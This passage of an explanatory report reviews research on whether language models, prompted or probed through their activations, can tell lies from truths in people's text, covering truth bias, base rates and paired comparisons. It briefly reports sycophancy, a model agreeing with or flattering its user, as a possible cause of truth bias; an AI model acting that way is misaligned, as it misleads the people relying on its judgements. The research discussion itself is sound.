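Velutharambath and colleagues also prompted general-purpose models to judge whether a writer was lying. They told the models that an honest person can be wrong, and that intention matters more than accuracy. The models still judged most texts honest. In the English DEFABEL training texts, Mistral-7B caught 23% of the lies and Llama-3.1-8B caught 9%. GPT-4o-mini flagged 12% of the lies and 13% of the truths, so its flags did not help distinguish the two.

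A strong truth bias can also hide some ability to tell lies from truths. In the later German training texts, GPT-4o-mini flagged 15% of the lies and 7% of the truths, and in the earlier ones 27% and 11%. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, although accuracy was only 54% and 50%. The model may have been checking facts. If participants believed the correct version of a claim more often than the wrong one, their lies would contain more errors than their honest arguments. DEFABEL labels belief and fact separately, but the two can still be correlated.

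Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reversed the bias, making the smaller models call more texts lies, Mistral-7B most of all. The researchers report the results as F1, a score that balances the share of lies caught against the share of accusations that are correct. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when F1 is averaged over both answers. The best prompts reached 0.53 to 0.57 on DEFABEL. One prompt appeared to reach 0.73, largely because the model had called everything a lie.

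The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, did not do substantially better. The truth bias returned with every type of prompt, and the lie bias under step-by-step reasoning largely vanished. Both models date from 2024, so the much stronger models of 2026 may perform differently.

The researchers also asked for a short reason with each verdict and grouped the reasons Mistral-7B gave for its mistakes. When it labelled a lie as truthful, it often cited an honest tone, emotion or a coherent story. For DEFABEL, it frequently cited factual accuracy and treated a stated personal belief as evidence of sincerity. When it labelled an honest text as deceptive, the most common reason it gave was that the text misrepresented facts or science.

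It also checked facts poorly. In four examples about camels, it judged all four writers truthful, though two argued that the humps store water and two argued that they store fat. It praised one of the arguments for water as clear and accurate. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdicts, but these reasons fit the pattern of its errors.

### A real ceiling or inflated scores

Loconte and colleagues believe that 74.4% reflects a ceiling of 70% to 75% on detecting lies from words. They point out that people who score statements by hand against a checklist reach about 70%, and that interviews designed to make lying more demanding reach 71%. If different methods give similar results, the limit may come from how people lie. That would also explain why better language technology has brought little improvement.

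The agreement is less impressive than it looks. A ceiling should be a maximum, but the 74.4% is an average, and FLAN-T5 exceeded 80% on both opinions and memories. The average is also higher than the theoretical maximum of about 68% for known cues combined, so either classifiers have found signs of lying that psychologists missed, or some of their accuracy comes from something else. Loconte and colleagues note that researchers have often tested the hand-scored methods on small samples, using the same statements that they used to set the scoring rule. That inflates the accuracy reported for those methods.

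Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes probably came more from regularities in particular datasets than from signs of deception. This fits the sharp drop in performance on unfamiliar kinds of lie and the large differences between datasets. When they gave prompted models a few labelled examples similar to the text being judged, scores rose sharply on the older opinions and the short factual statements, but not on DEFABEL. The older sets apparently contained patterns that a few similar examples could reveal.

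However, DEFABEL may be an unusually hard test. Its participants were trying to persuade, and a skilled debater can defend either side in much the same language. The instructions asked them to argue a position "even if it contradicts your own beliefs", so some readers may not count the results as lies. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that other kinds of deception, especially those with more at stake, could leave clearer traces. The training sets were also small, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since classifiers trained on only 800 texts from the cross-cultural opinions still scored up to 66%.

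Text length shows how hard it can be to tell a genuine cue from an artefact. In the older opinion data, people wrote roughly a quarter less when defending a view they did not hold. Lying may have made writing harder, or they may have put less effort into an essay they did not mean, since nobody had asked them to be persuasive. In DEFABEL, where writers could earn a bonus for a convincing lie, the liars' texts were no shorter. The headphones man also has money at stake, so in that respect he is more like the DEFABEL writers.

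The safest current estimate is that an assistant's trained classifier might reach 70% accuracy or more on a kind of lie for which it has many verified examples, but little better than 50% on any other kind. This assumes that honest and lying users produce their texts in the same way, which many of the datasets behind the 70% figure do not ensure.

Loconte and colleagues propose a large multilingual collection covering many kinds of deception, on which different teams could test their methods. They also suggest freezing a classifier before collecting its test data. To settle the dispute, such a collection would need labels based on independent evidence, and honest and false statements from the same sort of people, made through the same channel and with the same reward for being believed. Researchers would also need to keep entire kinds of lie out of the training data. If a frozen classifier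 still scored about 70% on those, there would be a general signal of deception in text, but a score in the low fifties would mean that the higher figures apply only to particular datasets.

Refund claims could supply part of this evidence. A retailer could save the first message from every customer who reports a broken product, and later have an engineer examine the product without seeing the message. To show that a customer lied, the retailer would also need evidence such as a photograph taken at delivery, because an honest customer might be mistaken about when the damage happened. With about 1,200 messages, half of them lies, a test would have an 80% chance of distinguishing 54% accuracy from guessing. None of these customers would yet have had a reason to study the classifier and word their messages to evade it.

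## General-purpose models asked to judge truth or lie

Most assistants run on a general-purpose model that nobody has trained to detect lies. In the experiments closest to an assistant judging its user, researchers show such a model one statement and ask whether the person is lying. In a zero-shot test, the model gets no labelled examples, so it relies only on its instructions and what it learned from ordinary text.

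In an early test, published in 2024 as *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock asked three chatbots to judge whether statements were true or lies. According to the summary in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), the chatbots called 99% of the statements true and caught 1% of the lies when asked neutrally. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, they still caught only 4.5% of the lies. When it stated, correctly, that half of the statements were lies, they caught 45% of them and still accepted 78% of the truths. Those models are long obsolete, and few later ones call so many statements true, but the wording of the prompt still strongly affects the verdicts.

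### Seven theories and 39,200 judgements

The largest experiment so far comes from Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. They took 700 statements from five published datasets:

- 200 hotel reviews from the collection that Ott and his colleagues started in 2011
- 200 spoken descriptions of friends and other acquaintances, whom the speakers said they liked or disliked
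- 121 transcripts from criminal trials
- 112 interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game
- 67 more interviews about cheating, with the interviewer's side of the conversation included.

Four models judged each of the 700 statements: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They judged each statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, making 39,200 judgements in total. One prompt contained only the theory's core principles. The other also included six relevant passages that a search program picked from the theory's main publications, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Levine devised one of the theories, truth-default theory, so he did not help build the search programs or analyse the results.

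Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost the same as the human benchmark. However, 416 of the 700 statements were true, so always answering "truth" would have scored 59.4%, higher than the models scored with any theory.

| Theory in the prompt | Accuracy | Answered "truth" | Truths believed | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 58.8% | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% |
| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% |
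| Verifiability approach | 55.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% |
| Leakage (liars' emotions show in their faces and behaviour) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% |
| Four-factor theory (lying causes arousal, emotion, effort and self-control) | 53.2% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 43.8% |
| Information manipulation theory (liars omit, distort or obscure) | 52.7% | 68.2% | 67.6% | 31.0% |
| Interpersonal deception theory (liars adjust to the listener) | 50.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% |

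Accuracy was 54.5% with the retrieved passages and 54.6% without them. Both versions included the theory's principles, so giving the models more theory did not help. This comparison does not show how accurate the models would have been with no theory at all.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models, but it also had the strongest truth bias. Because 59% of the statements in the collection are true, a truth bias raises accuracy by itself, so the model's lead is not good evidence that it was better at telling lies from truths.

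### Why instructions change the leaning more than the discrimination

The models were nearly as accurate in the first row of the table as in the second, but they judged very differently. With details and complications in the prompt, they caught about two lies in three and wrongly suspected almost half of the honest people. With truth-default theory, they caught one lie in eight and wrongly suspected one honest person in nine. Across all seven theories, accuracy varied by 8 percentage points and the share of "truth" answers by 56.

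The apparent differences in discrimination between theories in the table are mostly an effect of pooling the datasets. The average of the last two columns is about 60% for details and complications and 59% for the verifiability approach, but 49% to 52% for the other theories. The interviews about cheating supplied 156 of the 416 truths but 23 of the 284 lies. Under several theories, the models tended to judge hotel reviews truthful and interviewees deceptive, so they missed lies in the reviews and truths in the interviews.

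The seven theories' results look much more alike within a single dataset. The next table covers only prompts without retrieved passages, for the three datasets with equal or nearly equal numbers of lies and truths. Each range runs from the lowest theory's result to the highest.

| Statements | Answered "truth" | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 50% to 98% | 52% to 72% | 0.9 to 1.3 |
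| Descriptions of acquaintances | 18% to 91% | 51% to 53% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Court transcripts | 30% to 81% | 56% to 64% | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Accuracy can be misleading, as the hotel reviews show. With truth-default theory in the prompt, the models called 98% of the reviews true and were 52% accurate, which looks like guessing. With the verifiability approach, they called 57% true and were 72% accurate. But d′ was about 1.0 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so the models separated real reviews from fake ones almost equally well with both prompts. The main difference was their threshold for calling a review true. These d′ values are rough because they pool four models and because some of the shares of reviews called true are very close to 100%.

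One would expect this from the limit on any detector. A theory of deception contains no information about the person who wrote the message. It can direct the model's attention to useful features, but if the message has few of them, the theory mainly changes how readily the model answers "lie". For instance, people describing a friend seldom mention anything that a stranger could check. Under the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as suspicious, the models called 82% of those descriptions lies.

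Replacing truth-default theory with the verifiability approach raised the share of lies caught in these descriptions from about 10% to 85%, but it also raised the share of honest speakers under suspicion from 8% to 80%. If a retailer told its assistant to look for claims nobody can verify, the assistant might catch more customers who lie about receiving broken headphones, but also suspect most of those whose headphones really did arrive broken.

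### How a score can fall far below chance

In twelve earlier experiments, reported in *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judge whether people in recordings were lying. They varied the length and type of recording, the share of lies, and the persona assigned to the model, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate. The personas made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias.

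The model's best accuracy was 57.5%, for statements about friends, where it answered "truth" 72% of the time. But in interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of the interviewees to be lying. On some interviews where people score over 70%, it did worse than chance. With a realistic proportion of liars, its accuracy dropped to 15.9%.

A coin would be right half the time whatever the proportion of liars, so 15.9% can seem almost impossible. The formula from Park and Levine, which takes the base rate into account, shows how it can happen. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, gives figures for one of the experiments: the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. With equal numbers of each, that works out at 52.7%. If only 5 in 100 interviewees lied, the same rates would give

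0.95 × 19.5% + 0.05 × 85.8% = 22.8%

The model would be exactly as good at telling liars from honest people as before, with a d′ of about 0.2 in both cases, but the sample would contain far more of the people it tends to misjudge. Overall accuracy always falls between the accuracy on liars and the accuracy on honest people. Assuming the model was more accurate on liars, a score of 15.9% means it classified fewer than 16% of the honest interviewees as honest. Reversing all its verdicts would produce a score of 84.1%, but nearly all of that would come from classifying honest people correctly.

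A bias toward answering "truth" or "lie" cannot by itself push accuracy below 50% when lies and truths are equally common. Accuracy below 50% then requires misleading cues, which make honest people seem more suspicious than liars. The 2026 experiment may contain an example. When the prompt included interpersonal deception theory and retrieved passages, the models suspected 79% of the honest students and 71% of the cheats in the first set of interviews. Their accuracy was 28.8%, but it would have been about 46% with equal numbers of cheats and honest students. Most of the shortfall from 50% therefore arose because 94 of the 112 students were honest. The remaining few points could easily be due to chance, since only 18 students had lied.

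Markowitz and Levine describe the bias in the interrogations as a guilt bias towards people who deny wrongdoing. An honest denial and a false one can be nearly identical, and a model may treat being questioned as evidence of guilt. A customer who writes "I didn't drop them" in a complaint about headphones is also denying a transgression, so a model that readily believes what people say about their friends might not believe this customer. A truth bias found in one setting therefore may not protect honest users in another.

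### What labelled examples add

Prompted models have done much better on some material. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on the court transcripts, the full set of 320 descriptions of acquaintances and 1,600 hotel reviews. The researchers told each model that it was an expert judge of deception and asked for a one-word verdict. In some tests, the prompt also included two to ten correctly labelled statements, chosen either at random or by searching the same dataset for the statements most similar to the one being judged. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

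| Statements | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court transcripts | 67.6% | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Descriptions of acquaintances | 52.4% | 53.2% | 55.7% |
| Hotel reviews | 58.5% | 68.4% | 74.5% |

An ordinary assistant is given no examples, as in the first column, so the figure people are most likely to quote, almost 80% for court transcripts, does not describe its performance. The other two columns are also somewhat inflated, because Miah and colleagues report whichever number of examples worked best. The gap between random and similar examples on court transcripts is about ten correct verdicts out of only 121.

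Similar examples can also reveal the answer. For a fake hotel review, about seven of the ten most similar reviews were also fake, so a model could score well by copying the most common label among them. Miah and colleagues suggest that such examples may lead models to pick up patterns specific to the dataset. Those patterns may have nothing to do with lying, because the real and fake reviews come from different sources.

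To avoid this problem, the study also used a collection in which smartphone owners, all recruited through one research platform, wrote both the honest and the false reviews. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 that had scored 92.3% on the hotel reviews scored 73.4% on these. But GPT-4o without examples scored 64.2%, higher than on the hotel reviews. This may be the best evidence that a prompted model can detect something about lying itself in a single text, although it concerns one model and one kind of product review.

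The explanations the models wrote after each verdict suggest that they apply familiar cues from psychology, with mixed success. Miah and colleagues examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama had cited the amount of specific detail. Llama called all 67 reviews without much detail fake and all 19 detailed ones real. It was right 77% of the time, with 13 errors in the first group and 7 in the second. Vagueness was a poor guide for descriptions of acquaintances. Llama cited it 16 times, always as a sign of lying, but 11 of those speakers were honest. One had complained about a former friend loosely, as people do in conversation, without explaining what had happened. Honest speakers who praised a friend with many superlatives also aroused suspicion.

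### Whether court transcripts contain other clues

GPT-4o classified 67.6% of the court transcripts correctly without any examples, which is well above chance even with so few statements. This result would matter a great deal if it reflected lie detection, because defendants have much more at stake than laboratory volunteers. But the model could have classified the transcripts correctly in several other ways.

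Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues (2015), in *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*, assembled the collection from public recordings and labelled it using verdicts and police investigations. When a court had found a defendant guilty, they typically took the lies from the defendant and the truths from witnesses at the same trial. Other truths came from people who were wrongly convicted and later exonerated. A model can therefore do well by identifying the speaker's role in the case. In the paper's two sample transcripts, it is easy to guess which speaker was on trial. The truthful one is a victim's account of lying face down while robbers searched the house, and the deceptive one is a man's denial that he had anything to do with a woman's disappearance.

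Some of the trials were also famous. The man's denial includes the missing woman's first name, so a language model trained on news coverage of the case may judge the denial by the reported verdict instead of his wording. An assistant has no such information about the shop worker who says she is a nurse.

Ryan reports in *AI Lie Detection*, a student project at Stanford University, that the collection has only 56 speakers and that two defendants account for 33 of the 121 clips. The procedure Miah and colleagues describe for finding similar examples does not exclude other clips of the same person. GPT-4o may therefore sometimes have had a labelled statement by the defendant it was judging, which could explain part of the rise to 79.6%.

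The speaker's sex can also help predict whether a clip is labeled truth or lie. Mambreyan and Punskaya (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, built a program that guessed the sex of the person in each trial video, then answered "lie" for women and "truth" for men. Using one type of video feature, this method was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a classifier trained on the real labels, although the sex-based method had a lower AUC (0.59 against 0.69). A transcript can also reveal the speaker's sex, as when one speaker in the deceptive group mentions a cruise with her husband.

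GPT-4o may not have used these clues. Researchers could test this by asking it to identify each case, removing the names, and comparing defendants' false statements only with defendants' true ones. Until someone does, the court results are weak evidence of how well a model would judge an unknown user.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might help them detect lies. Barkett and colleagues compared three reasoning models with standard models from the same companies, and also tested two more OpenAI models. Each of the eight models judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The first prompt was neutral, the second said the text might be deceptive, and the third said half of the texts were deceptive. On average, the reasoning models answered "truth" 59% of the time and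 their standard counterparts 71%.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (neutral, suspicious and base-rate prompts) | Answered "truth" | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Reasoning | 67.0%, 74.5%, 67.0% | 50% to 58% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Standard | 54.5%, 55.0%, 62.0% | 85% to 95% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 69.5%, 59.5%, 63.0% | 29% to 67% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Standard | 62.5%, 58.5%, 55.5% | 56% to 80% | 0.6 |
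| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 52.5%, 61.0%, 56.5% | 69% to 93% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Standard | 54.0%, 50.5%, 52.5% | 53% to 60% | 0.1 |

The best score was 74.5%, from o3 under the suspicious prompt. The model accepted 74% of the real reviews and caught 75% of the fakes, while GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% under the same prompt. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a model's tendency to assume honesty and lets it examine the text more analytically.

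The last column complicates that explanation. GPT-4.1 rarely called a review fake, but it was nearly always right when it did. Under the neutral prompt it caught 10 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flagged 1 of the 100 real reviews. Its average d′ was as high as o3's, and with a better threshold it could have reached about 70% accuracy. For the two OpenAI models, reasoning therefore seems to have changed how readily they called reviews fake, but not how well they told fake reviews from real ones. The Anthropic and DeepSeek reasoning models told them apart somewhat better than their counterparts, but with 200 reviews per prompt those differences are uncertain.

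Reasoning did not reliably remove the truth bias either. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini identified 7% of the fakes under the neutral prompt and 32% when the prompt included the base rate. In experiments by Miah and colleagues, small standard models were less accurate on court transcripts when they reasoned before answering than when they explained their answer afterwards. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 58.1% for Llama and from 68.2% to 58.7% for Google's Gemma 2.

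Barkett and colleagues interpret high accuracy on truths combined with low accuracy on lies as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. This is hard to establish from hotel reviews, because their writers were not the models' users and a general habit of answering "truth" would produce the same figures. Sycophancy could strengthen an assistant's truth bias when it judges its own user, since calling a statement a lie would mean disagreeing with that user.

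The 74.5% result may also be a poor guide to how well models would detect new lies. The reviews have been public since 2011, and Barkett and colleagues accept that the models had probably seen them in training, though they believe the effect was negligible. Even without having seen a particular review, a model that has read many travel websites might recognise the style of a genuine one. On the descriptions of acquaintances, which offer fewer such shortcuts, GPT-4o never got above 56% in the experiments by Miah and colleagues, even when given similar labelled examples. Prompted models also did little better than chance on the arguments in DEFABEL.

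### Models the evidence does not cover

The newest models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and most of the others date from 2024 or 2025. None of the experiments includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which are generally far more capable. Those models might be better at telling lies from truth when the text contains usable evidence, such as contradictions within a long account. We can't predict from these results whether a new model will lean toward judging statements as truths or as lies. Researchers have tested one model from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they asked it to compare paired statements instead of judging a single one.

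## Comparing a statement with the same person's other statements

An assistant with memory can compare a new message with the same user's earlier ones, which psychologists call a baseline. Some people ramble and others give few details, so a short, vague account means little unless you know how the person usually writes. If the headphones man has always sent the retailer long messages full of dates and order numbers, "they arrived like this" is more unusual from him than from a customer who never writes more than a line.

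The test of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an attempt to use such baselines with language models. In *Lie detection and language models*, the blogger Philosophy bear (2026) looked for earlier work that compared a speaker's statements with each other, and found only studies in which people rather than language models made the comparison.

### Four statements from each speaker

The blogger used the descriptions of acquaintances on which GPT-4o never got above 56%. They come from the *Miami University Deception Detection Database*, a collection of 320 videos that Lloyd, Deska and colleagues released in 2017. The 80 speakers are Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with 20 in each group. Each speaker chose one person they liked and one they disliked, and described each twice, once honestly and once dishonestly.

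| What the speaker claims | About the person they like | About the person they dislike |
|---|---|---|
| To like the person | Truth | Lie |
| To dislike the person | Lie | Truth |

This design keeps the topic and the speaker the same across lies and truths, unlike the hotel reviews. The labels still depend on the speakers following instructions, since nobody can check whom they really liked. People who watched the videos and judged the statements one at a time were right 51.8% of the time.

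### Reading a model's activations

Philosophy bear worked from transcripts and mostly did not ask a model for its opinion. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Activations reflect the word and its context. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations instead of word counts.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated true from false factual statements with 94% accuracy, using activations from one layer of the small model Llama-3-8B. Judging a speaker's honesty is a different task. A model may have learned from its training data that Paris is in France, but it has no record of whether a student in Ohio likes her sister's friend, so a probe on the Miami transcripts has to rely on how the speaker talks.

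The blogger used Ministral-3-8B, a small model trained only to continue text. For each transcript, they averaged the activations from the 17th layer, in the middle of the network, into one list of 4,096 numbers. They fitted one logistic regression to the claims to like someone and another to the claims to dislike someone, training each on only about 140 statements at a time. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data.

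Philosophy bear ran three tests, each giving the classifier more help than the last. In the first, it classified single statements. In the second, it was given two claims of the same kind by one speaker, such as two claims to like someone, and had to pick the lie. In the third, it was also given the speaker's other two statements, correctly labelled. For comparison, the table includes a simpler classifier based on word frequencies.

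| Judge | Single statements | Pairs from one speaker | Pairs, with the speaker's other statements labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 74.8% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Classifier on word frequencies | 67.3% | 76.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | – | 69.2% | – |
| People watching the videos | 51.8% | – | – |

An error in one speaker's transcript left 318 usable statements, or 159 pairs. The classifier's 74.8% is close to the 74.4% average that Loconte and colleagues found across the field, but well above the 67.9% reached by the best text classifier that Miah and colleagues trained on the same recordings, a fine-tuned transformer called RoBERTa. The blogger fixed the layer and the regression settings in advance, so a lucky choice is less likely to explain the difference.

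GPT-5.6 Sol picked the lie in 110 of the 159 pairs and the classifier in 139, although Philosophy bear estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol is hundreds of times larger than Ministral-3-8B. The blogger concludes that a model's activations can contain an answer that the model cannot give when asked. That may be true, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because the classifier had learned from many labelled examples of exactly this kind of lie, while the blogger only asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a verdict. A classifier trained on the word frequencies of labelled statements also beat GPT-5.6 Sol. A fairer test would give GPT-5.6 Sol the same labelled statements, or compare its answers with a probe of its own activations.

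### Why pairs are easier

Judging a single statement requires a threshold for how suspicious it must be to count as a lie. A judge who compares two statements from the same person, knowing that exactly one is a lie, only has to pick the more suspicious one. Truth bias can't spoil the result, because the judge can't answer that both are true.

Signal detection theory gives the size of the advantage. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a judge with the best threshold classifies Φ(d′/2) of single statements correctly. In a pair, the judge is right whenever the lie seems more suspicious than the truth. The gap between the two averages d′, but both vary, so the standard deviation of the gap is √2 instead of 1. Accuracy on pairs is therefore Φ(d′/√2), a relation that Landy derives in *Signal Detection Theory*. If z is the z-value of the accuracy on pairs, d′ equals z√2, and the first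 formula becomes

equivalent accuracy on single statements = Φ(z/√2)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, z is 0.50. Dividing by √2 gives 0.35, and Φ(0.35) is about 64%. With only 159 pairs, the plausible range is 58% to 69%. The 64% compares with 51.8% for humans and 52% to 56% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the newer model is somewhat better at this task.

The formula assumes that the two suspicion levels vary independently, as they would for statements from two strangers. When both statements come from one person, that person's habits of speech affect both and partly cancel out in the comparison, which is the benefit of a baseline. A judge who is right about 74.8% of single statements should be right about 83% of pairs from strangers. The classifier scored 87.4% on pairs from the same speaker. So of the 12.6 points it gained, about 8 came from the easier task of choosing the lie from a pair, and fewer than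 5 came from both statements having the same speaker. That smaller gain amounts to seven pairs and could be luck, though word frequencies show a similar surplus of 3 points. Pairing each lie with a truth from a different speaker would measure the benefit directly.

### Feelings rather than lies

Philosophy bear found that a lie detector trained on claims to like people did worse than chance on claims to dislike them. A general lie detector should have worked at least a little on both. The activation pattern that distinguished lies from truths in claims to like people was unrelated, or even slightly opposite, to the pattern in claims to dislike them.

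The design of the database explains why. Its liars either hide dislike behind a claim to like someone or hide affection behind a claim to dislike them. If some of the real feeling shows in their words, coolness suggests a lie when the speaker claims to like the person and honesty when the speaker claims to dislike them. Warmth suggests the reverse. The classifier seems to detect the real feeling, but it can use that to identify lies only because it also has information about which feeling the speaker claimed.

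The method might therefore expose a user who tells an assistant that she gets on well with her manager when she can't stand him. The blogger published the results to warn about that kind of intrusion. But there is no reason to expect the method to work on the shop worker who claims to be a nurse, because her lie is not about whether she likes someone. It may also fail on the man with the broken headphones, who may be just as annoyed as a customer whose pair really did arrive damaged.

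The task was probably also easier because every speaker talked about the same topic, which makes differences between lies and truths stand out more. Philosophy bear also tried word frequencies on the embedded lies that Loconte and Kleinberg collected, where people described many different events, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 55%.

The 94.3% result needs the most caution, and the blogger calls it provisional. It comes from 149 correct choices in 158 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.5% to 97.4%. To judge a speaker's two compliments, the program first calculated how the activations for the lie differed from those for the truth in the same speaker's two complaints. It then compared the compliments along that direction and treated the one further toward the false complaint's side as the honest one, as the explanation about feelings predicts.

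However, each speaker described the same two people twice. If the program could match a complaint and a compliment as both being about Bob, and the complaint was labeled a lie, it could infer that the compliment was true without detecting anything about the speaker's feelings. To check, Philosophy bear had a program sort each speaker's four statements into two pairs, one for each person described. It succeeded for 21 of 79 speakers, compared with about 26 expected from guessing among the three possible groupings. This is only partly reassuring, because one of the three groupings pairs the two compliments and the two complaints. A program that matches similar texts may often choose that grouping, even if it could match the statements by person when that grouping was excluded.

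The classifier may also work better for some people than for others. It was correct on 74 of 80 pairs from women and 65 of 79 from men, and on 73 of 79 pairs from white speakers and 66 of 80 from Black speakers. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial gap. On single statements, the classifier flagged about a quarter of the truthful statements as lies in every group.

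### A model of one politician's tweets

Researchers can train a classifier on one person alone if they have enough labelled statements from that person. Van Der Zee, Poppe and colleagues did this for Donald Trump in *A Personal Model of Trumpery* (2021), using tweets that *The Washington Post* fact-checked during his first term. They counted how often each of 469 tweets from February to April 2018 used words from about a hundred categories, and built a model from these counts. The newspaper had judged 30% of these tweets incorrect. They then tested the model on 484 tweets from the three months before February 2018.

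The model identified 68% of the incorrect tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 74%. Randomly labeling tweets as incorrect at the error rate of the first set would have scored 61%. Calling every tweet correct would have scored 77%, because only 23% of the test tweets were incorrect. But the AUC was 0.79, so the model distinguished the two groups better than chance.

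Van Der Zee and colleagues compared the model tailored to Trump with 24 models from earlier research on other people and settings, after refitting the weights of all the older models to his tweets. The best of these reached 69%, about five points below the tailored model. Because of the refitting, the gap suggests how much choosing the word categories to suit him helps, but it does not show how a classifier trained on strangers would have done.

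The larger problem is that an incorrect tweet is not necessarily a lie. Van Der Zee and colleagues argue that an honest mistake should not change a person's language, so the differences they found suggest that the errors were not random. Yet honest errors can still cluster in certain kinds of tweet. Trump's incorrect tweets were longer (40 words against 31 on average), more negative and more likely to contain words about money, while the correct ones had more religious words and mentioned other accounts more often. A long attack on a trade deal contains more that a newspaper could find wrong than a thank-you message or a holiday greeting does. Tweet length alone predicted whether a tweet was correct with 64% accuracy. A model could use these differences to identify incorrect tweets without learning anything about when Trump believed what he wrote.

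### Twenty-five pairs from one user

An assistant that has talked with someone for months might have an even better baseline. *How large language models separate truth from lies by modeling the user* reports a test in which ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each read 25 pairs of autobiographical claims by a user they were familiar with. Both picked the true claim in 24 pairs and missed the same one. The paper puts the probability of this result by chance at 1 in 45 trillion.

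That figure is 25 divided by 2⁵⁰, the probability that two people tossing coins would each get 24 right and make the same mistake. It rules out coin-tossing but few other explanations. The two models read the same pairs, so anything that made the false claims stand out would have helped both, and their agreement adds little independent evidence. They may have known some of the facts from earlier conversations, or the user may have invented claims that didn't fit with the rest of their life. The main limitation is that all 25 pairs came from one person. More pairs from the same user would give a more precise estimate for that user but wouldn't show whether the models could identify false claims from anyone else.

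### What an assistant would need

An assistant with memory can compare a user's statement with earlier ones, but it usually doesn't know which of those were true. If the shop worker has claimed to be a nurse since her first conversation, her baseline includes the lie, and repeating it will look normal. Users can also misreport past conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions that refer to conversations that never took place, to see whether the assistant accepts the false premise.

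An assistant can use unlabelled statements to look for contradictions. Brennen and Magnussen recommend this over studying verbal cues, because when a person's statement conflicts with an earlier one, at least one of them is often plainly a lie. If the shop worker asked last week how to fold jumpers for a window display, the assistant has reason to question her claim to be a nurse. But she may have two jobs, or share the account with her sister.

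Comparing style, as in the Miami analysis, requires much more information. The 94.3% result required one known truth and one known lie from the same speaker on closely related matters, and a guarantee that exactly one of the two new statements was false. Philosophy bear points out that an investigator could often collect such material or get a suspect to produce it. A retailer could collect it for a few customers by having an engineer examine every product they return. Most customers return too few products for this to work, and if a retailer has already proved one of a customer's refund claims false, that is a better reason to doubt the next claim than its wording.

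## Whether follow-up questions expose liars in interviews

If an assistant has no earlier statements from a user to compare, it can ask follow-up questions. When a shop worker claims to be a nurse, the claim alone gives a detector almost nothing to work with, but her answers to five questions about her ward might give it more. Psychologists have studied this mainly with human interviewers and volunteers who lie to them in person. In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection*, Levine (2019) counts more than two dozen experiments since 2006 in which people did much better than the usual 54% accuracy by relying on something other than a speaker's behaviour.

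Follow-up questions can help expose liars by producing facts that the interviewer can check or by making liars sound less like honest people. Checkable facts are useful however fluently the liar writes, but liars' wording will differ from honest people's only if the question is harder for liars to answer.

### Questions a liar has not prepared for

Liars who expect an interview usually prepare for it. A traveller who invents the theft of her suitcase, for example, will have thought about what was in it and when she noticed it was gone. If she says she bought a coffee at the station and then found the case missing, the interviewer can ask how long she queued and where she stood in relation to the counter. An honest traveller can try to remember, but a liar has to invent an answer on the spot. Psychologists call these unanticipated questions and expect liars to answer them in less detail.

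Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether unanticipated questions help the interviewer. Sixty students walked across campus to collect box files from another building. Another 60 stayed behind, read the same instructions, studied the same map and had five minutes to prepare a story about having gone. All of them expected an extra £5 if they convinced the interviewer.

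Ten doctoral students, who did not know who was lying, each conducted 12 interviews from a script of ten questions. The first five were always general. The last five were either also general, about how the person had planned the errand, or about space and time, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door. Later, 111 visitors to a university open day each read the last five questions and answers from six of the interviews and judged for themselves whether each person was lying.

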